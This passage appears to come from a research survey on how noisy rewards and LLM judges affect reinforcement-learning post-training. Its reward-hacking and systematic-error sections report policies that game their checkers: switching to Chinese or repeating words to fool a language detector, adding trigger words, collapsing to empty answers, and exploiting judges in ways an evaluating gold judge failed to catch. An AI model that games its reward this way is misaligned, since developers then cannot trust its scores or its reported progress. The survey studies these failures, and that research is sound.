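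$$J = 1 - a - 1 = -a$$

An answer key taken from the model's own mistakes matches answers the model tends to give, so J is negative on that problem and training reinforces the mistake. Consistent with this, the policy's average reward during training was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the clean ones, which means it reproduced its old mistakes more easily than it produced the right answers. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation-bias loop.

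They also tried answer keys drawn at random from the numbers 1 to 1,000. Almost no response matches such a key, so J is close to zero and theory predicts drift in no particular direction. In practice, the drift lowered the model's scores by 6.7 to 27.8 points, depending on the benchmark.

Zhu and Kang separately tested the effect of mistakes that people had made. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a set of questions to translate into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

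### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic reward errors on sums of three to six decimal numbers. They generated new problems throughout training and set the difficulty so that both policies started at roughly 20% accuracy. The table gives accuracy after 500 training steps.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
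|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a harmless stock word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a word tied to a bad habit | 0.6% | 2.0% |

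The random errors mostly delayed learning, but when the checker rejected half of OLMo3-7B's correct answers, the model still scored 13.5 points lower than in its run without added errors.

The policies learned to work around systematic false negatives. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B repeated English words until the language detector misclassified its responses. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

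Systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every response earned full reward by about step 50, so rewards within each group became equal and learning stopped. The harmless stock word led to a similar plateau, because the policy could add it to a sound calculation. The word in the last row usually came with imitation code and an invented result, so rewarding the word reinforced those too.

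Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a conditional advantage. Let S_t be the set of responses that contain feature t, and let A*_i be the advantage that response i would have under a perfect checker. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

The conditional advantage is positive if responses with the feature tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. For example, in a group with four right answers and four wrong ones, a feature found in one right answer and three wrong ones has a conditional advantage of −0.5.

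They then trained 51 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Two of the phrases each appeared in 12 to 13% of responses at the start. Accuracy plateaued at 68% with the phrase that had a conditional advantage of 0.27, and collapsed to 2% with the one that had −0.13. A third phrase had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The policy trained with it stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy.

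J measured before training would not have predicted the collapse to 2%. The checker that caused it began with a false-positive rate of roughly 13%, so its J was about 0.87. The checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did far less harm, although its J was only 0.5. A checker with a lower initial error rate can even do more harm. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right value, the checker initially made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides, but the policies ended up less accurate.

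The effect also depended on how consistently the error occurred. When the damaging word earned false reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit the error. An inconsistent judge may therefore be harder to exploit than one that makes the same mistake on every call.

An error's effect also depends on what the model already tends to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the damaging word during training, so that error had no effect on it. However, it could already produce nearly correct answers, and accepting near misses lowered its accuracy at every tolerance except the strictest. The main pattern held over three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but only on this one kind of arithmetic and with features the researchers had chosen.

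### Gains from random rewards

If rewards are unrelated to correctness, J is zero and the policy shouldn't improve. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported an apparent exception in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), where random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and that the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. They describe three competing explanations.

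The original explanation is that the clipping rule can strengthen whatever the policy already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of code, which helps it solve math problems. If this is right, the gains should disappear without clipping, and models with less useful tendencies shouldn't gain.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the MATH-500 test problems. Given 60% of the text of each problem, the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards would then help the model recall answers, and the gains should disappear on new problems. The paper tested coin-flip rewards, reversed verdicts and rewards for matching the model's most common wrong answer. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

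*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for the memorized answers and identifies layers that it links to recalling them. But it treats questions that changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives the third explanation, that the effect depends on how strong the model already is. The paper argues that clipping introduces too small a bias to teach the model anything, and that random rewards mainly change the model's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over different responses). If so, strong models of any family should be able to improve with random rewards, and the paper reports gains outside the Qwen family. It also notes that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but this doesn't answer the memorization argument, which is about the test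 problems.

The weak results on newer tests suggest that memorization explains much of the Qwen gain, but gains in other model families need a different explanation, so more than one mechanism may be at work. Zhu and Kang found correct labels in the "wrong" dataset, which helps explain why training on that dataset had worked nearly as well as training on clean labels. Random rewards use no labels, so this finding can't explain the gains from them.

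The dispute also weakens the evidence from other noise experiments. Noisy rewards may contribute little to a Qwen2.5 model's improvement on MATH-500, and this could affect Lv and colleagues' main result. Gupta and Joshi report that 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. Egashira and colleagues largely avoid the problem by using newly generated sums, which the model can't have memorized.

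### Why the losses differ so much

Two rewards with the same 40% error rate can be very different. If a checker flips 40% of verdicts at random, J is 0.2 on every problem. If 40% of the answer keys are wrong and the rest are right, the average J is 0.6 − 0.4a, which is higher than 0.2 for any a below 1. But J is zero or negative on the problems with wrong keys, and training on those problems again repeats the error instead of averaging it out. An error that the policy can trigger may start out rare and become more common during training. Because of these differences, the robustness reported by Lv and colleagues does not contradict the serious damage reported by Zhu and Kang.

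The effect of reward errors also depends on the model, but no model family is consistently robust to them. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' mathematics runs, but on Plesner and colleagues' programming task it peaked at 0.643 with 20% whole-group flips, compared with 0.658 with clean rewards. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing, while Qwen3-4B lost up to 27 points.

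The effects of regularization and training length are harder to separate. El Mansouri and colleagues used both a penalty for moving away from the reference model and a fixed training budget, so their results don't show how much of the lost performance longer training would have recovered.

### From answers to rationales

These experiments rely on a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. No such program exists for most rationales, so researchers have no correct verdicts to add errors to and no reliable way to measure the harm to training. The experiments also leave out the most common use of a rationale judge, which is to add its score to a reliable outcome reward, so they can't show how much harm the judge's noise does in uniform groups.

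Plesner and colleagues' unit tests come closest to a rubric, since each program gets several verdicts that add up to one reward. Independent errors in 10% of those verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.6 points. However, a rationale judge has to assess an argument rather than check what a program does, and its errors on different criteria may well be correlated.

Lv and colleagues also tried open-ended questions, using reward models trained to different levels of accuracy. The policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model beat the one trained with a 75%-accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with a 65%-accurate model by a net 25%. But the least accurate reward model's scores also varied less, so accuracy may not explain the whole gap. The reward models also read only the final response, not the reasoning before it. A closer test would use a task in which a program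 can check each step, such as formal proof, and add errors to the verdicts on the steps while leaving the outcome reward unchanged.

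## Experiments that train models against real judges

A real judge's errors depend on its prompt and on what the policy writes, which changes during training. Experiments with real judges are therefore closer to practice than experiments that add errors artificially, but it is harder to tell which errors caused a result. For open-ended tasks, researchers often also need another judge to grade the trained policy.

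### The form of the verdict

Zhang and colleagues varied how a judge applies a rubric and trained policies with each version. They compared True/False verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, and one call per criterion with a single call for the whole rubric. They also had the judge write its critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all.

The experiments trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical or scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The larger GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on two test sets per subject. With eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, this gave 16 comparisons for each change.

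| Change | Tied rewards | Judge's accuracy | Policy scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings instead of True/False | Fewer in 8 of 8 | Higher in 3 of 8 | 10 of 16 |
| Critique after the verdict instead of before it | More in 6 of 8 | Best of the three options in 5 of 8 | 12 of 16, equal in 2 |
| One call for the whole rubric | More in 7 of 8 | Lower in 7 of 8 | 6 of 16 |

Ratings can separate responses that a True/False judge scores equally. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they led to better policies than True/False verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, although they lowered that judge's accuracy in all four of its combinations. The accuracy figures for the two formats aren't fully comparable, because a rating one point away from the reference counts as 90% correct, while a True/False verdict is either right or wrong. With the smaller judge, ratings led to better policies in only three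 of eight comparisons.

Winning 10 of 16 comparisons is weak evidence that ratings are better. If the two scales were equally good, ratings would win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons 23% of the time. Only five comparisons had a gap larger than the variation between repeated runs of either protocol, and ratings won four of them.

The evidence for putting the verdict first is stronger. When the option with no critique is included, verdict-first judging produced the best policy in 10 of 16 comparisons and tied for best in two more. It was best or tied for best in all eight comparisons with the smaller judge, but in only four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then give the verdict that fits it, which can't happen if the verdict comes first.

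Ties don't explain this result, since verdict-first judging usually produced more of them. In one combination, ties also made little difference to the trained policies. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing critiques, 69% of response pairs had equal rewards early in training, and 39% of groups gave no signal. When it wrote critiques first, the figures were 35% and 6%. The trained policies still scored almost the same, at 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other medical test.

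Marking the whole rubric in one call made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. In one scientific combination, the share of groups wasted because their rewards were identical rose from 3% to 34%. The policy's scores fell modestly by comparison, from 0.558 to 0.547 on one test and from 0.516 to 0.494 on the other.

All these scores depend on GPT-OSS-120B, which also helped supply the reference verdicts for measuring accuracy. With True/False verdicts, policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge scored higher than those trained with the smaller judge in seven of eight comparisons. GPT-OSS-20B is probably the better judge, but the policies may also have learned to give answers that GPT-OSS models rate highly.

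Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge. Ratings scored higher in three of four comparisons, verdict-first judging beat critique-first in three of four, and the single call scored higher in two of four. These figures use each run's best validation score at any checkpoint, which favors runs that fluctuate more. In the one comparison where verdict-first judging did worse, it scored 0.498 against 0.533, a gap larger than its three gains combined.

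### Accuracy as a predictor

Training with an inaccurate judge can leave a policy worse than it was before. According to Gupta and Joshi, *VerifyBench* (2026) found that this happened with judges that were 81% accurate or less, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the policy.

The policy's decline at 81% judge accuracy is surprising. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that accuracy corresponds to a J of 2 × 0.81 − 1 = 0.62. If the errors were random, the policy should have improved, only more slowly. The errors may have been systematic, or J may have fallen as the policy's answers changed. The 81% and 92% figures come from one set of experiments and may not apply to other tasks.

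The size of the judge can matter too. In Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments, the best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model as the verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

Smaller differences in accuracy are a poor guide to which judge will train the better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), in which a checklist-based judge trained better policies than specialized reward models did, even though the reward models had been more accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgments on fixed texts.

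### A prompted judge of rationales

*Correct Is Not Enough* tests a prompted judge on rationales themselves. In its method, TraceLift, the policy writes only a plan for solving a problem. A second model with frozen weights, the executor, turns the plan into a program, and unit tests check the program. The reward is

$$r = 0.5\,x + 0.5\,s\,u$$

where x is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, s is a score for the quality of the plan between 0 and 1, and u is the plan's measured benefit. To estimate u, the training program runs the executor three times with the plan and three times without it, and subtracts the second pass rate from the first.

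Suppose the executor passes in two of three runs with the plan and one of three without it. Then u is 0.33, and a plan with a quality score of 0.9 earns an extra 0.15. If the plan makes no difference, u is zero and the quality score has no effect on the reward, however noisy it is. If the plan makes the executor worse, a higher quality score lowers the reward.

The researchers trained a scorer to supply s, using 6,000 problems, each with one sound rationale and several with planted errors. The scorer rated the sound rationale above a flawed one in 99% of pairs on grade-school math problems held out from training. For comparison, the researchers prompted Qwen2.5-7B to score plans with the same rubric.

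| Reward for the Qwen2.5-7B policy | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.49% |
| Unit tests only | 52.28% |
| Unit tests, plus prompted judge × benefit | 51.54% |
| Unit tests, plus trained scorer × benefit | 54.89% |
| Unit tests, plus trained scorer alone | 51.55% |

The prompted judge gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 plans from training, or 95.5%. Scores this uniform come close to the constant score in the paper's proof. Let q be the executor's chance of passing with a given plan, q₀ its chance without a plan, and c the constant score. The expected reward is then

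$$0.5\,q + 0.5\,c\,(q - q_0) = 0.5\,(1+c)\,q - 0.5\,c\,q_0$$

The last term is the same for every plan in the group, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the mean. The remaining term is q multiplied by a positive constant, which ranks the plans exactly as the unit tests would on average.

The proof predicts that a constant judge does no better than unit tests alone, but it doesn't explain why the prompted judge did slightly worse. The gap is only about nine of roughly 1,200 test problems, so it may be due to chance. Another result supports this explanation. Estimating u from five pairs of runs instead of three should make the reward more precise, but the share of problems solved fell from 54.89% to 53.18%. The researchers suggest that more averaging weakened useful differences between plans. The drop could equally be due to variation between training runs, since the paper reports three-run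 averages for its main results but not the number of runs for these variants.

The trained scorer's advantage over the prompted judge is larger, at 3.35 points, but it depended on multiplying the score by the plan's benefit. When the researchers added the score directly to the test result, the policy did no better than with the prompted judge. The scorer's ability to recognize planted errors was therefore not enough to make its score a good reward for rationales. A plan can be well reasoned and still omit a detail the executor needs.

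### Mistakes about a whole kind of question

Some judges reject correct answers to one kind of question much more often than to others. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used 814 training runs to study what policies learn from such judges. The judges scored short factual answers, not rationales.

Two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were trained for 120 steps on sets of 750 trivia questions. A response received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 if it was "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

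The main judges were five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct. With a cutoff of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore also tested higher cutoffs. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted about 35% of answers.

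On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works, 83% of Llama's answers were correct. A judge that accepts only 35% of all answers must therefore reject at least 58% of the correct ones (1 − 0.35/0.83). The Qwen judge accepted slightly more than 35%, rejecting 56% of the correct answers and accepting 2% of the wrong ones.

That gives a J of 0.42, which would predict improvement if the policy had to answer. But a right answer earned only 0.44 on average, less than the 0.5 for "I don't know". When a policy can abstain, a positive J doesn't guarantee that training favors right answers over abstaining.

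The judge's rejections were also uneven. Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the researchers asked new questions about 187 former-state capitals that Llama had previously answered correctly, and it said "I don't know" for 98% of them. It did so for only about 1% of present-day capitals. When the researchers prevented Llama from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused, which shows that it hadn't forgotten the answers.

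To check whether the 12 answers caused the refusals, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied the rejections of another judge, Mistral-Nemo. They then changed only the grader's verdicts on those 12 answers.

| Correct training answers rejected, of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama refused | Former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

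Each figure is the average of two runs, which sometimes differed widely. With no rejections, Llama refused 9% of the capitals in one run and 54% in the other. Even so, every run with all 12 rejected had more refusals than any run with none rejected. With a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, changing the 12 verdicts raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%.

Llama also distinguished between the two kinds of capital more sharply than its judges did. When Llama named the right capital, the OLMo judge still rejected the answer for 84% of former states and 46% of present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused to answer for 89% of former states but only 5% of present-day ones.

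Overall refusal rates can hide such a loss. Yue and Vance compared policies trained against the judges with policies trained against an answer key that rejected right answers at random, matched so that both groups abstained equally often. Per 100 new questions, the judge-trained policies refused 25.5 that they could have answered, and the others refused 26.6. But with random rejections, Llama lost only 50% of its correct answers about the capitals of former states, and Qwen lost 19%. A developer would need to count refusals by kind of question to notice the difference.

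The problem also appeared with cutoffs that a developer might reasonably choose. When each judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama lost 42% of the capitals with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, but only 3% with the Gemma judge and 7% with the OLMo judge. Losses in individual runs with the Qwen and Mistral judges ranged from 10% to 68%, so a single run would be a poor guide to the risk at this setting.

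A majority vote of five judges didn't help. At the strictest setting, the panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the policies lost 85% and 95% of the capitals. The panel was better than its members at separating right answers from wrong ones overall, but the judges tended to reject the same right answers. A looser panel would have rejected only two to four of the 12, but Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with it.

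Judges' verdicts on individual answers, whether right or wrong, had little effect on how policies answered new questions. On training questions, judges rewarded wrong answers from the policy trained against them 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. Training with the answer key, with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, or with a judge that had the reference answers corrected only about one extra answer per hundred new questions. Preferences about the form of an answer carried over more readily. A grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

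A judge of rationales might similarly teach a policy to avoid a whole style of argument, but nobody has tested this in the same way. The policies here could always get half marks by abstaining, which most rationale rewards don't allow. Yue and Vance tried to extend the result to another refusal task, but their attempt was inconclusive because the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories.

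### The model's own vote as a grader

Since the policy gained so little knowledge from the graders, Yue and Vance tried a grader with no knowledge of its own. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy. If at least 20 of the answers matched, the matching answer became that question's answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

They then scored the trained policies on new questions, giving 100 points for a right answer and 50 for "I don't know". Across six combinations of policy and question set, the policies trained on their own votes averaged 0.2 points below those trained on the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The policies refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals of former states that they had answered correctly before.

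None of the 18 runs collapsed into refusing every question. With the real answer key, four of six Qwen runs did collapse this way on one question set, where string matching against the key rejected more than a third of the right answers.

The vote works less well when the untrained policy's samples often agree on a wrong answer. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen's most common answer was right only half the time even when 29 of 32 samples agreed. A threshold of 20 therefore rewarded too many wrong answers, and the policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained on the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 removed the gap, but finding that number requires some labeled questions. Better-informed graders also did better than the vote. Policies trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own vote, and the judge with reference answers gave a gain of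 3.1 points.

Yue and Vance counted an answer as right if it matched the answer key or if Sonnet, which was also one of the graders, accepted it in an audit. This overlap is less worrying because human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of the items they could settle.

The votes were also fixed before training began, whereas Gupta and Joshi describe a run that took its labels from majority votes during training. The accuracy of that run's rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Voting also has no simple equivalent for rationales, because two sound arguments can be worded differently.

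### Reward hacking

In longer runs, a policy can learn to exploit its judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as the truth, making it the "gold" judge, and trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. They then used the smaller judges' scores as rewards to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on general user requests for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded the results.

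The non-reasoning judges gave a score directly. Most policies trained against them reached nearly the maximum reward, but their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. This happened with every size of non-reasoning judge, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though larger judges delayed it. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy didn't prevent it.

The reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained further with reinforcement learning. The gold judge's scores for policies trained with these judges kept rising.

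Agreement between the small judges and the gold judge didn't predict this difference. The table gives agreement on fixed texts, where 100 is perfect.

| Judge in training | Agreement | Did the gold judge's scores reveal hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Yes |
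| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | No |

The third and fourth judges had almost equal agreement but opposite results. The success of reasoning judges seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that small judges do better when they give the verdict first. This may be because the reasoning judges had learned their reasoning from a stronger model, while Zhang and colleagues only prompted theirs for a critique.

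The high gold scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy had learned a consistent way to earn high scores without doing what users asked. The gold judge also overrated these outputs, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the pattern.

The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. That put it above several much larger models, although the benchmark's prompts, judge and scoring method all differed from those used in training. The policies based on the other two models didn't do as well on this benchmark.

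Policies trained against the reasoning judges were therefore still reward hacking, but the evaluation no longer detected it. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, so they may well have picked up its weaknesses, in which case a policy that exploited a reasoning judge would also exploit the gold judge. The gold scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a shorter experiment might have shown steady progress and ended before the problem was obvious.

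Hacking can also happen quickly and depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi report that in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics collapsed when a yes/no judge supplied the reward. Most of those policies ended up giving empty or near-empty answers, and this behavior was established within about 170 steps. If half of all runs collapse, a study with one run has an even chance of missing the problem, and a study with three runs still has a one-in-eight chance.

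Scorers that assess reasoning steps are vulnerable too. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also summarize, rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained by training against such a scorer, so much of the gain had come from wording rather than logic. In *VeriGate* (2026), training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a step scorer as the outcome reward reduced its accuracy on grade-school problems from 71.1% to 31.2%. Both experiments used models trained to score steps, so the results may differ for prompted judges.

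### Wrong verdicts and wrong rubrics

A rubric reward can rise while answers get worse for two reasons. The judge may make an error and credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet. Or the rubric may leave out something important, so a poor answer can meet every criterion and the judge can score it correctly. For example, if a medical rubric gives points for each risk an answer mentions and none for clarity, even a perfect judge could give full marks to a long list of warnings.

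*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found both problems, according to Gupta and Joshi. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training.

This was hard to predict from the judge's average error rates. Measured against a panel of leading models, the judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8% of met ones, which gives a J of 0.83. If answers meet half the criteria, only about 10% of the credit such a judge gives is wrong. But training selects for changes that raise the reward, including those that raise it only because the judge makes a mistake, so wrong credit can make up a much larger share of the credit gained during training than of the total.

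With a strong judge, the share of wrong credits didn't grow in this way. Yet when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge reduced the number of wrong verdicts but didn't make the rubric a good measure of quality. This preference is strong enough to take seriously, but it isn't conclusive, because the judges without a rubric are also language models with preferences of their own.

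Changing the rubric also affects the result, even when the kind of reward stays the same. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubric writer had reference answers. In another experiment, reversing the criteria cut the policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out lowered it only gradually. A reversed rubric rewards the policy for getting worse, whereas an incomplete one can still reward improvement on the criteria it includes.

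## Trials of methods for reducing judge noise

### Repeated scoring and voting

The simplest way to reduce judge noise is to score each response several times and average the scores. If R is the reliability of a single score (the share of its variance due to quality), the average of m independent scores has reliability

$$R_m = \frac{mR}{1+(m-1)R}$$

With R = 0.55, four calls give a reliability of 2.2/2.65, or about 0.83. Doubling the calls to eight adds less, raising it to about 0.91.

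Averaging a judge's scores over repeated calls doesn't remove errors that recur on every call. Suppose quality accounts for 55% of the variance in single scores, a stable preference for long answers accounts for 20%, and random variation accounts for 25%. Averaging four calls shrinks only the random part, to 6.25 points, so quality's share rises to 55/81.25, or 68%. Even unlimited calls couldn't raise it above 55/75, or 73%.

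In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) tried repeated scoring in training. Their judge was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model prompted to rate whole responses from 1 to 10. They first had it score eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 16 times each. They compared the 16 rankings of each set of responses using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The median was 0.61, below the minimum of 0.9 that they suggest for stable training.

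For some responses, the standard deviation of the scores across calls reached about 4.5 points, which can happen only if the judge gives 1 on about half the calls and 10 on the rest. The prompt's instruction to give the lowest score to any response that broke even one requirement probably contributed to this.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with 1, 8, 16 or 32 judge calls per response and used the most common score as the reward. The training algorithm was MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With one call, the trained policy won 53.2% of comparisons against its untrained version, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash. Voting raised the win rate to at most 54.6%, with 16 calls, and 32 calls did slightly worse. The test had 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the gain from voting could be due to chance.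 Each training step had 512 responses, so using 16 calls per response increased the number of judge calls per step from 512 to 8,192.

Developers can also combine different judges. Leung and colleagues suggest either pooling judges that disagree or choosing judges that agree. Choosing for agreement is risky because two judges that make the same mistakes agree perfectly. Pooling is limited because judges' errors are correlated, and the five-judge vote that Yue and Vance tested in training didn't prevent refusals. Gupta and Joshi report that *CARE* (2026), which accounts for shared errors when combining verdicts, beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In another study, combining judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independent votes. Neither study trained a policy.

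### Splitting a graded score into thresholds

Patel and colleagues designed ODRPO to get more out of a single noisy score. It targets outlying scores, which inflate a group's standard deviation and so shrink the differences among all the other responses. It works in three steps:

1. For each level k on the judge's scale, the program gives a response 1 if its score is at least k and 0 otherwise.
2. At each level, it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO would for a right-or-wrong reward.
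3. It adds up the results across levels, with a weight w_k for each.

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{\mathbb{I}[r_i\ge k]-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

In an example group of eight responses, four deserve a 6 and four deserve a 7. The judge gives one of the 7s a 1 and scores the rest correctly. Every response passes level 1 and none passes levels 8 to 10, so those levels contribute nothing. At each of levels 2 to 6, the seven responses that pass get +0.38 and the outlier, which fails, gets −2.65. At level 7, the three that pass get +1.29 and the five that fail get −0.77. If the levels are weighted equally, a response scored 6 gets 5 × 0.38 − 0.77, or about +1.12.

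| Method | Scored 6 | Scored 7 | Wrongly scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, if the judge had made no mistake | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| GRPO | +0.13 | +0.67 | −2.56 |
| ODRPO, equal weights | +1.12 | +3.18 | −14.00 |
| ODRPO, Gini-Median weights | −0.91 | +4.76 | −10.65 |

Under GRPO, the outlier cuts the gap between a 6 and a 7 from 2 to 0.54. Under ODRPO with equal weights, the gap is 2.07, because it depends only on level 7. However, the 6s now have positive advantages, and the outlier's own advantage is enormous. The Gini-Median weights correct the first problem. They favor levels that about half the group passes and reduce the influence of levels below the group's median score:

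$$w_k = \sqrt{k}\left(0.1 + 4\mu_k(1-\mu_k)\,e^{-\max(M-k,\,0)/2}\right)$$

where M is the median. No version rescues the response that the judge misscored, since the program can't distinguish a mistaken 1 from a deserved one.

The trial used the same judge with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and two base algorithms, GRPO and MaxRL. ODRPO with Gini-Median weights scored 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than the base algorithm in all four combinations, averaged over three benchmarks. The largest relative gain Patel and colleagues report is 14.8%, from 14.2% to 16.3% on a test of whether answers stick to a supplied document. One of the four combinations lost 1.7 points on a test of following instructions.

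Resistance to outliers may not be the main reason for these gains. The weights matter a good deal in the example, but in training with GRPO, equal weights alone raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's average from 46.9% to 47.8%, and the Gini-Median weights added only 0.3 points more. Patel and colleagues also show that, with more than two possible scores, GRPO's updates do not necessarily follow the gradient of any single objective, while ODRPO's do. ODRPO loses this guarantee with either the Gini-Median weights or the rescaling across the batch, both of which they used in their experiments.

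ODRPO adds no judge calls, and its training steps took about as long as GRPO's (30.4 seconds compared with 31.1). With one call per response, it reached a win rate of 57.2% in the MaxRL comparison, higher than MaxRL with any number of votes. With 32 calls per response, it reached 59.8%, so voting and thresholds may work well together. ODRPO does not correct for a judge that consistently overrates long answers, and with yes/no verdicts it has only one useful threshold and reduces to GRPO.

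### Calibrated rewards

A calibrated reward matches how often responses are correct, but calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful. If a policy is right 60% of the time, a judge that scores every response 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but gives no signal about which responses are correct.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's method, Calibrated Decision Rewards, targets the judge's overconfidence and its sensitivity to the order of answer options. The judge generates no text, so its scores have no sampling noise. Calibration makes the size of each difference in score meaningful. An uncertain judge gives the responses in a group similar probabilities, which should lead to a small update. Standard GRPO would undo this by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so Agnihotri and Kapoor train with Dr. GRPO, which omits that division.

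1. The judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added output layer that gives a probability for each of several named options. The developers trained this layer for general decision-making, without reward data.
2. The judge receives the problem and the response but no reference answer. It gives the probability that the final answer is correct, once with "correct" listed first and once with "incorrect" first, and the program averages the two.
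3. The program adjusts the average p with two fitted numbers, α and β:

$$r = \sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta\right)$$

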